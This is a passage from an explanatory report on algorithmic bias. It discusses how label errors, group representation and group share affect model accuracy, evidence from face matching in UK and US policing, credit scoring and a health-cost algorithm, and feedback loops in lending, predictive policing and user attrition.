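Groups that a model cannot identify can still be affected, because enough errors will lower accuracy for everyone, much as in the Compas results. Comparing accuracy between groups would not reveal this problem.

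The size of the mislabelled group matters too. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to detect dense tissue in mammograms and grouped the images by the make of scanner, which a second model could identify perfectly. For one make at a time, they relabelled 30 per cent of the patients in the second-densest of four categories as having low density.

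They then chose a cut-off that gave a 10 per cent false positive rate on a separate validation set, and ran the experiment with both correct and faulty validation labels. The table shows the true positive rate for the mislabelled make.

| Mislabelled make | Share of images | No label errors | Errors in training only | Errors in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92% | 75% | 73% |
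| GE | 8.3% | 91% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 92% | 90% | 52% |

Correct validation labels protected the large group, Hologic, from errors in the training labels, but did not protect the small groups. Those errors lower the model's scores for dense images of the affected make. When that make is Hologic, a cut-off based on correct labels moves down with the scores. When it is Fujifilm, the unaffected Hologic images still determine the cut-off, which is then too high for Fujifilm. Faulty validation labels harm Hologic most because its mislabelled dense images count as false positives, and the cut-off rises to exclude them. These groups are makes of machine, and the experiment used only one rate of error, so the figures may not apply to groups of people.

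### When the model represents groups separately

Ceccon and colleagues showed that a group's share often matters little when the labels are not altered, but they did not explain the exceptions. Alloula and colleagues looked for an explanation with eleven training mixes, in which one group supplied from 0 to 100 per cent of a fixed number of cases, in steps of 10. Their four datasets contained coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments labelled as toxic or not. They first trained a base model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it on each mix.

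The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share of the fine-tuning data rose. They report slopes from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy was 14 percentage points higher when the group supplied all the fine-tuning data than when it supplied none. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the difference was 13 points for groups defined by the source of the skin-lesion photographs and 9 points for groups defined by whether a comment mentioned sexual orientation. In the chest X-rays, it was 3 points for groups defined by the angle of view and less than one point for groups defined by age, sex or race.

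None of the usual explanations consistently accounted for these differences. A group's share of the base model's training data did not significantly predict how much the group gained from more fine-tuning data in any of the three real-world datasets. Low initial accuracy and a shortage of positive cases predicted the gains in only some of the datasets.

Alloula and colleagues propose that balance between groups matters when the model represents the groups separately. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. A network that sorts digits into odd and even gives red and green digits similar representations because colour is irrelevant to the task, so it still works on red digits after being fine-tuned only on green ones. But it has to distinguish a 3 from an 8, so its accuracy on higher digits drops sharply when the fine-tuning data contain only lower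 ones.

They prove one part of this claim. Let ε be the total variation distance between two groups' representations, meaning the largest difference between the groups in the probability of falling in any given region. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap. For two models fine-tuned on different mixes,

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

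If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, the group's accuracy can change by at most five points, whatever the mix of groups. The proof works because any rule based on the representations has to treat the groups almost alike.

The theorem applies only if both models share the same fixed representations and differ only in the final step that turns those representations into predictions. The test population must stay the same, and "accuracy" means balanced accuracy. The groups must also have similar representations, both among people with the outcome and among people without it. If they do, the balance between groups in the training data matters little, but different representations do not prove that it matters a lot. By the same reasoning, a model's balanced accuracy cannot differ between the two groups by more than ε, so the theorem gives a strong guarantee only where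 the model is already about equally accurate for both.

The distance is also hard to measure. Alloula and colleagues estimate it for one number in the representation at a time and average the results. This can understate the true distance, while small samples raise the estimate. In the skin-lesion data, even groups formed at random appeared to be more than 0.25 apart, so the theorem would have allowed accuracy to change by 50 points.

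The measure worked better as a predictor. Groups with more distinct representations gained more from a larger share of the data, including when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model or trained one from scratch. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Results were similar for two large radiology models, each trained on over a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by angle of view or type of scan raised accuracy by about three points, but balancing by sex or race had little effect. In a more direct test, the researchers penalised a model during its initial training for representing groups differently. Its average accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to zero, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 79 to 74 per cent.

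This is compatible with the mislabelling experiments. A model can tell sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, but it does not necessarily use that information in a diagnosis. If fluid around the lungs looks much the same in men and women, a model trained on correct labels can detect it without using sex, so it may not need plenty of images of both sexes. When the labels for one sex are wrong, using sex helps the model predict the recorded diagnosis. Jones and colleagues found direct signs of this in models trained on faulty labels, whose representations held more information about the group when the group was easier to identify. They found no significant relationship in models trained on the original labels.

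### How far the results reach

These experiments mostly reduced a group's share of a large dataset, which can still leave many cases from that group. The NIH collection has 30,805 patients, about 46 per cent of them women, and Ceccon and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the patients, with one image each. After they deleted 80 per cent of the women, about 2,300 remained, compared with the bank's 80 minority loans. In Alloula and colleagues' data, the slopes were on average about twice as steep where one group supplied less than a tenth of the cases.

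Their base models had also been trained on data from every group before fine-tuning. When they trained models from scratch, a group's share of the data had roughly ten times as large an effect on its prediction error as when they retrained only the final step. A developer who adapts an existing model may therefore need fewer minority cases than one who trains from scratch, if the existing model's training data included similar people.

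Fixing the total number of cases simplifies the comparison, but few organisations have to drop one group's records to add another's. A hospital that collects more X-rays of women would normally keep those of men. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting records without replacing them, but they started from full datasets. Neither experiment shows what happens when a lender goes from 80 minority loans to 800, the range where the scaling formula for group errors predicts large gains.

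The groups were also few and broad. A comparison of white and non-white patients can miss a problem that affects one ethnic group, and Alloula and colleagues warn against concluding from such a comparison that ethnic balance is irrelevant. Some null results are also imprecise. In the German credit data, the 7-point gap had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs, so deletion could have done considerable harm without producing a significant result. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased, meaning only that they added no errors to them. Mistakes in the original labels remained in both the training and test data.

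In experiments from 2026, changing a group's share of the training data affected results in some cases but not in others. In *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), researchers removed one ethnic group at a time from the training data of a face detector. This had little effect on how well it detected Asian or Indian faces, but it became worse at finding Black faces once it had trained on none. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of fake videos of people talking, trained on either a balanced or an unbalanced set. Each set had 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos. In the unbalanced set, 40 per cent of the people were White and 11 per cent Black, and men outnumbered women by almost two to one. Detectors trained on the balanced set were consistently more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups. Because sex, ethnicity and age all changed together, the test does not show which of them mattered. *Fairness-informed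 Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that drawing equal numbers from each group does not necessarily give fairer results than random sampling.

A group's size can also change how developers' corrections affect it. Ionescu and colleagues simulated reweighting with correct labels and varied the size of the group with the higher illness rate. Reweighting lowered the predicted odds of illness for that group's members by about 7 per cent when the group was the majority and by about 23 per cent when it was the minority. The effect differs because the method pulls each group towards the overall illness rate, and a small group has little influence on that rate.

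The bank could run its own version of these experiments by deleting its 80 minority loans, retraining the model and comparing it with the original. It would need other minority borrowers with known outcomes to test both models on. If it had another eight defaulters, each one would move the true positive rate by 12.5 points. In seven of Ceccon and colleagues' eight main comparisons, deleting the whole group changed the gap by less than 12.5 points.

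## Evidence from deployed systems in policing, credit and health care

People who study a deployed system can rarely retrain it on different data, so they compare its outputs across groups. This can show that a gap exists and how large it is. How well they can explain the gap depends largely on how much of the system they can inspect.

### Face matching in policing

In a police face search, software compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with a gallery of people whose identities the police know. It gives each gallery image a similarity score and returns those that reach a chosen threshold. If the person is not in the gallery but the search returns somebody anyway, that is a false positive. If the person is in the gallery but the search does not return them, that is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases misses. (Commercial gender classifiers,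 which guess a person's sex from a photograph, do a different job.)

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching algorithms submitted by developers. In 2019 it reported that most had different error rates for different groups. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than three.

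Large differences remain in more recent results. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with a gallery of about 350,000 people, grouped by sex and four regions of birth. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for East European women who were not in the gallery gave a false positive. In one result that NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40 per cent. In another, the rate was no more than three times as high as for East European women.

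Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances of finding a lookalike. Allowing for this, the rate per comparison was still about 60 times as high. In a hypothetical example from NIST, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery gives a false positive about 20 per cent of the time (20,000 ÷ 100,000), against 0.8 per cent for a man. Making up a smaller share of the gallery lowers a group's false positive rate, but here not by enough to offset the much higher error rate per comparison for women.

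NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a continually updated page of results, explains that false positive rates differ when an algorithm's similarity scores are shifted for one group relative to another. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.50 in one group and 0.55 in the other. With a threshold of 0.8, about 135 of every 100,000 comparisons in the first group give a false positive, against 621 in the second. With a threshold of 0.9, the figures are 3 and 23. Raising the threshold nearly eliminates the absolute gap but increases the ratio between the groups from about five to seven. A ratio is therefore a poor guide to how many people are affected unless it is reported with the threshold and the underlying rates.

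NIST gives two reasons for the differences in false positives: developers do not train their algorithms on diverse enough data, and they do not train them to equalise false positive rates. There is some indirect evidence for the first reason, underrepresentation. In the 2019 tests, false match rates were generally higher for people from East Asia and Africa, but NIST noted that some Chinese algorithms had higher rates for Europeans. Their developers probably had more photographs of Chinese faces. But NIST tests finished algorithms and does not vary their training images, so it cannot say how much of a gap each cause explains. The gaps in false positives appear even with good portraits, although underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people can increase misses.

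### The Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the algorithm UK police were using to search the Police National Database. Police made about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used 3,914 photographs of 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and White men and women. NPL searched the gallery both for people who were in it and for people who were not.

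| | False positives, threshold 0.8 | False positives, threshold 0.9 | Correct person returned, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. Separate comparisons by ethnicity and by sex would have hidden this difference. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2 per cent) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1 per cent). Each ethnic group had an equal share of the gallery, so the gallery's make-up cannot explain the gaps between those groups. However, the test included only 60 Black women, who each supplied several photographs, so a few faces that the software often confuses with others could have greatly affected the 9.9 per cent rate.

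With the threshold at 0.9, the software produced no false positives but missed more people, and it missed Black people most often. The threshold caused nearly all these misses. Without one, the software ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

The police appear to have used a threshold below 0.9. The Home Office says that at the police setting, a search returned the correct person over 99 per cent of the time if that person was in the gallery, compared with 92 per cent at 0.9 in NPL's test. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the system with the known bias. The police's choices therefore partly determined the size of the gap in practice, whatever its origin in the training data.

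A threshold of 0.9 might not have prevented every false positive in real use. The police gallery is about 100 times as large as NPL's, and NIST expects false positives to increase with gallery size if an algorithm compares the probe with each image in turn. Some other algorithms keep the rate more stable as the gallery grows.

NPL's earlier test of an NEC algorithm shows the same dependence on the threshold. MCTD, a technology policy centre at the University of Cambridge, noted that the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police had no statistically significant variation by race, age or sex at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that significantly more Black people than Asian or White people had false positives at 0.58 and 0.56. These thresholds can't be compared with Cognitec's, because each developer chooses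 its own scale for similarity scores.

NPL notes that the harm from a false positive falls mainly on the person in the gallery, who may come under suspicion, and not on the unknown person in the probe. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check the results, and that nobody makes decisions based solely on a match. NPL tested only what the algorithm returned, so its figures do not show how many errors those checks caught. The ICO, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias until late November 2025.

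NPL's test does not show why the scores differed. Cognitec said later upgrades had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*; the police database used version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current. If the company is right, much of the gap was avoidable, but the improvement could have come from more varied photographs, a different training method or both. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), whose algorithm the Home Office intends to use in a new national matching service, also says it was in the top tier for fairness in false positives in NIST's latest tests of searches. A shortage of minority faces in the training data is a plausible cause of the gaps in face matching, but none of these tests measures how much it contributed.

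### Thin files in credit scoring

Blattner and Nelson used a panel of credit reports covering 50 million US consumers between 2009 and 2017, linked to data on mortgages, lenders and the consumers themselves. This let them follow people whom mortgage lenders had refused. They counted a refused applicant as having defaulted if the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is an imperfect substitute for a mortgage default, but it let them evaluate credit scores on refused applicants as well as people who got mortgages.

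Researchers tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, by measuring its AUC, or how well it ranked future defaulters below other applicants. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

A short credit history makes a credit score less precise, but not necessarily too low. When someone has only one loan and two years of history, a single late payment or a lucky run of good months can change the score a lot. This noise makes some people's scores too high and others' too low, and the errors can cancel out across the group, whereas bias would make the group's scores consistently too low.

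Noise can still reduce a group's chances of approval, because a lender that knows a score is imprecise should give it less weight. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender with only a credit score would estimate an applicant's creditworthiness as

estimate = (h × score + h₀ × group average) / (h + h₀)

h is the precision of the score, or 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true creditworthiness within the group. Suppose that the group average is 0, h₀ is 1 and an applicant scores 2. If the noise has a variance of 1, the lender's estimate is 1. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as high for minority applicants, which makes the variance about 4.8 times as high. The same score of 2 then gives an estimate of about 0.3. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve the first applicant and refuse the second,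 although their scores are identical and neither group's scores are systematically too high or too low.

Imprecision pulls weak applicants' estimates up towards the average and strong applicants' estimates down, so its effect on approvals depends on the cut-off. In the fitted model, lenders approve about 35 per cent of minority applicants and over half of the others. The average minority applicant is below the cut-off, so pulling minority applicants' estimates towards that average leaves fewer of them above the cut-off.

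Earlier researchers found that people with the same credit score default at different rates in different groups, and many took this as evidence that the scores are systematically biased. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that random error in the scores can produce this pattern on its own when the groups' true default risks differ. The pattern can therefore occur without systematic bias, but the simulations do not rule out such bias.

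They also checked whether lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard. US banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending to poorer communities, so they could use the extra loans to measure how often borrowers near the cut-off default. If banks had demanded more of minority applicants, minority borrowers who only just qualified should have defaulted less often than other borrowers who only just qualified. The default rates were about the same, 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for the rest. A gap in approvals can therefore arise even when lenders apply much the same risk standard to everyone.

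### How much thin files explain

A shortage of minority applicants in the training data did not cause the gap in the scores' accuracy. Blattner and Nelson built their own models using data on 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 22.9 per cent, or more than 80,000, were from minorities, compared with the invented bank's 80 minority loans. The gap stayed virtually the same when they fitted a separate model to each group and when they reweighted the groups to count equally. The models for different groups used similar features in similar ways, so a shared model lost little accuracy by treating the groups alike.

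The difference lay in what each person's credit file contained. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The AUC was also 0.72 for people with a serious past default, compared with 0.82 for people with none, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have such a default on file. Scores were also more accurate for people who had held a mortgage, and minority applicants were less likely to have had one.

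To estimate the combined effect of file thickness, default history and having a mortgage, the researchers sorted applicants' files into nine types based on these factors. Differences in the mix of types explained 46 to 53 per cent of the gap in accuracy, depending on which groups the researchers compared. Thin files account for only part of that share, because it also reflects differences in default history and mortgages.

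Most of the remaining gap was among people with no recorded default, whose first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a disadvantaged group. One possible reason is that these groups borrow more from lenders that do not report to the main credit bureaus. The researchers added data on payday loans, which are small, short-term and expensive, but the gap did not shrink. This may be because, according to earlier research, people who apply for payday loans are often already behind on debts that appear in their standard credit files. Another possibility is that minority and poorer households have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults harder to predict from any record of past borrowing.

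Blattner and Nelson used their model to estimate the effect of making minority applicants' credit scores as precise as everyone else's. Minority applicants' approval rate would rise by eight percentage points, closing about half the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the increase would come from applicants whom lenders had refused but would have approved had they known the applicants' true risk. For low-income applicants, the rise would be only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores would also lead lenders to refuse risky borrowers they had been approving.

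This estimate assumes equal precision, which longer files alone would not achieve. If the effects were proportional, making minority applicants' files similar to other people's would close only about a quarter of the approval gap. The rest of the gap reflects other differences, including in underlying default risk, which discrimination in the labour market may contribute to. The estimates depend on a simplified model of competing lenders and on ethnicity inferred from names and addresses.

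When the researchers removed information such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, leaving the model with only credit scores, the disparity in mistaken refusals grew. This is one reason for lenders not to rely on scores alone.

### Health costs as a substitute for health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a health care algorithm for which sparse records were not the main problem. US hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year. The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile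 and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from its training label, medical costs, which the developer chose on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty, mistrust and discrimination may have kept Black patients from getting as much care. Accurate predictions of Black patients' costs therefore understated their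 needs.

An audit that used costs as the outcome would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The researchers found the racial gap in health only when they compared scores with a separate measure of health. An auditor at St George's would likewise have needed a measure other than the selection panel's gradings.

A simulation estimated the effect on selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures are shares of the selected group, not a Black patient's chance of selection. The simulation also used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no real system could know in advance.

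To get a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. All three used the same patients and the same features, again excluding race. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent for risk.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
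|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share without adding any records. More records with the original label would only have made the model better at predicting costs. But the improvement was much smaller than in the simulation, because a model with a better label still has to predict future illness from past insurance claims.

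Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the disparity because they had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and training target, along with records of what happened to the patients. They point out that outsiders without access to the training data, the target and the method can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. They expect similar label problems in other tools, such as policing tools that predict recorded crime and hiring tools that predict supervisors' ratings.

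Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients whom doctors and administrators enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 per cent. The reviewers saw information from each patient's records, but the score still largely determined who got into the programme. This does not show that police officers' checks of face matches fail, because comparing faces is a different task, but it is a reason to measure the effect of such checks before relying on them.

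When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the same patients, features and training process, but replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. This was an experiment on the developer's data, and the two sides planned to include improvements in a later version of the product. The new label may also have faults. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so if Black patients see doctors less often than they need to, the records will still undercount their conditions.

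## How a system's decisions shape the records it learns from next

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so each round of its decisions determines which outcomes the next model can learn from. The health care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not have this gap in its data, because insurers recorded every patient's costs whether or not the algorithm selected that patient.

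### Why pessimistic errors last

Suppose the invented bank earns £600 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £4,400 on each default. It breaks even when 12 per cent of borrowers default, so lending to the minority, whose true default rate is 10 per cent, is profitable. Eight of its 80 past minority borrowers defaulted, but with slightly worse luck it could have been 11. The bank would then have estimated a default rate of about 14 per cent and, if its model treated all minority applicants alike, refused every one of them. Without new minority borrowers, the bank would not discover its mistake, and retraining on the same 80 loans would give the same estimate every year.

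Chance can make the bank's estimate of the default rate too low as well as too high, but only an estimate that is too high lasts. If just five of the 80 had defaulted, the bank would have estimated 6 per cent, kept lending and seen the figure rise towards 10 per cent as more loans came due.

A lender is much more likely to stop lending to a small group by mistake, and it then collects no new repayment records that could correct the error. If the true default rate is 10 per cent, a set of 80 borrowers will include ten or more defaulters about 28 per cent of the time, enough to push the estimate above 12 per cent and stop the lending. For 5,880 majority borrowers with the same true rate, the chance of an estimate above 12 per cent is less than one in a million.

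In practice, models usually refuse people with particular features, such as thin credit files, rather than a whole group, and then learn nothing more about people like them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two situations. If the lender decided using only recorded features, a model can reasonably extrapolate from accepted to refused applicants. If loan officers also used information missing from the file, such as a court judgment, accepted and refused applicants differ in ways that the data cannot show. Reweighting the accepted borrowers cannot correct for those differences, and it cannot supply cases of a kind that the lender has always refused.

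Lenders often try to fill the gap by assigning likely outcomes to refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version uses the old model's predictions and can pass its errors on to the new one. Kozodoi and colleagues could test such methods unusually well because their data from a real lender included loans approved at random. They concluded that even their improved version of reject inference has only modest potential. Better estimates of how a model would perform on all applicants were more useful, and using them to set the approval rate could raise profit by about 8 per cent.

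The same problem arises in many other fields. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

### An urn model of police patrols

Missing records can do more damage in policing than in lending. A lender that stops lending to a group keeps its old estimate, but software that receives no new crime records from a district may treat the district as safer. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with one officer, two districts and an urn. The urn holds a different colour of ball for each district, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into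 the urn.

When both districts have the same crime rate, the mix of colours eventually settles at a random proportion, which need not be half and half. The odds of each proportion depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every proportion is equally likely.

Now suppose that a visit uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in district A and 11 per cent of the time in district B. If patrols are to match crime, the officer should spend 11 days out of 21, or 52.4 per cent, in B. But the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

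(B's share × 11) / (B's share × 11 + A's share × 10)

When B's share is 52.4 per cent, this chance is 54.8 per cent, so B's share tends to keep rising. The same happens at any share below 100 per cent, because B's higher crime rate both brings it more visits and means each visit uncovers more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

The drift towards B can be very slow. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, B's share would typically reach 90 per cent only after trillions of recorded crimes. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records. In a simulation using estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, California, each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols were going to one of the two districts, although it had only 56.7 per cent of the crime.

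Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that removes the double counting. After the officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other district's colour. If the officer spends 90 per cent of days in A, this discards 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. The chance of adding a ball is 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate for A, and 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate for B. The patrol shares cancel out, so the mix of colours in the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to how often police visit the district serves the same purpose without discarding any records.

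The researchers also tested the correction on the published algorithm of PredPol, a US company that sold crime-prediction software. In year-long simulations, the uncorrected algorithm's patrol shares varied widely from run to run. With the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the right ratio.

The correction works only if patrols discover crime in proportion to its true rate. If officers record twice the share of the offences they encounter in one district as in another, the urn model converges to the skewed recorded rates.

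Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because reports can come from districts without patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally in the Oakland example, the researchers' formula gives the busier district about 60 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 56.7 per cent. This assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found some New York neighbourhoods report the same problem to the city's public complaint system three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more white residents.

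### Evidence from Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who published their own simulation in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared police records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. They ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

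The algorithm produced that result by reproducing a skew already in the records, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent officers, and included the extra crimes in the data for later predictions. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city then widened. However, they had assumed the 20 per cent figure, and nobody had measured how much extra crime such patrols would uncover.

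Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and used crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that the Oakland data included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that reports also depend on police attention and residents' willingness to come forward. The researchers chose drug crime because health surveys measure it independently. The feedback result does not depend on those surveys, since targeted patrols would add extra crimes to the records and skew them even if they were representative at first. But The Markup (2021), a US news outlet, notes that the Oakland study did not use predictions from deployed software. Independent studies of such software are rare because the companies have not released their raw data.

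A randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department provides some field evidence. Between 2011 and 2013, officers received a daily map of 20 small target areas, chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst. The maps were assigned at random, and officers did not know which kind they had. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested between the two kinds of map. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

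The trial does not refute the simulations. Its algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, using crimes reported mainly by the public, so new arrests did not feed directly into its predictions. The researchers did not test whether patrols became more concentrated over time, and they had too little data to rule out an increase in stops and searches. They also could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods. The American Mathematical Society notes that PredPol grew out of research by Brantingham's team, so the researchers were not independent evaluators. Brantingham and colleagues suggest that there may be reason for pessimism about systems that use arrests or predict crimes where officers have discretion over enforcement.

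### When poorly served users leave

People can also drop out of the records by choice. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study services such as speech recognition, where users who get poor results may give up. For each group,

users next round = current users × share who stay + newcomers

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join a system every round, and each round 10 per cent of the first group's users and 30 per cent of the second's leave. The groups settle at 10,000 and about 3,300 users. The second group then supplies a quarter of the training data, so the next model may serve it worse and drive more of its members away.

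A disparity can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one simulation, two groups began with the same size and similar accuracy, but chance differences gradually led the model to favour one of them. After 500 rounds, almost all the data came from that group. This happens when improving predictions for one group makes them sufficiently worse for the other, and when users are sensitive enough to errors. A developer who watches only overall accuracy could mistake this for progress because, as *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out, overall accuracy can rise as a poorly served group shrinks and its errors count for less.

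A minimum service level can stop the decline. In an example using Hashimoto and colleagues' formula, 1,000 people join each round, 120 of them from a minority, and at most 90 per cent of any group's users stay. The service then has at most 10,000 users, so keeping the minority at a tenth of them means keeping 1,000 minority users. This requires retaining at least 88 per cent of them each round, since 880 plus 120 newcomers makes 1,000. The developer therefore has to keep the minority's error rate low enough for 88 per cent to stay, which is hard to verify because nobody knows exactly how users respond to errors.

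The researchers' training method works without data on who belongs to which group. It ignores cases with errors below a threshold and gives extra weight to larger errors, which protects any group above a chosen minimum size. They tested it on next-word suggestion software trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets using different versions of the software and say whether they would keep using it. The method raised the share who would keep using the software from 70 to 85 per cent among workers copying African-American English tweets, and slightly lowered it among those copying Standard American English tweets. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were copying, and the researchers simulated all later rounds.

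Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. The cases with the largest errors may not come from groups that have faced discrimination, and bad data can be mistaken for data from a poorly served minority.

### Five types of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types of feedback loop by what a decision changes. The table gives a lending example of each.

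| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example from lending | Problem it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or uses the system | People from a group with many refusals stop applying | Underrepresentation |
| Individual | A person's actual circumstances | A refusal makes someone less creditworthy | Historical disadvantage |
| Feature | The recorded description of a person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Faulty measurement |
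| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank sees repayment only for people it accepts | Underrepresentation |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Faulty measurement |

Several of these loops can operate at once. The urn is a model loop, and users who leave a service create a sampling loop. Some loops also involve strategic behaviour, as when people open extra lines of credit to improve their scores without becoming better able to repay.

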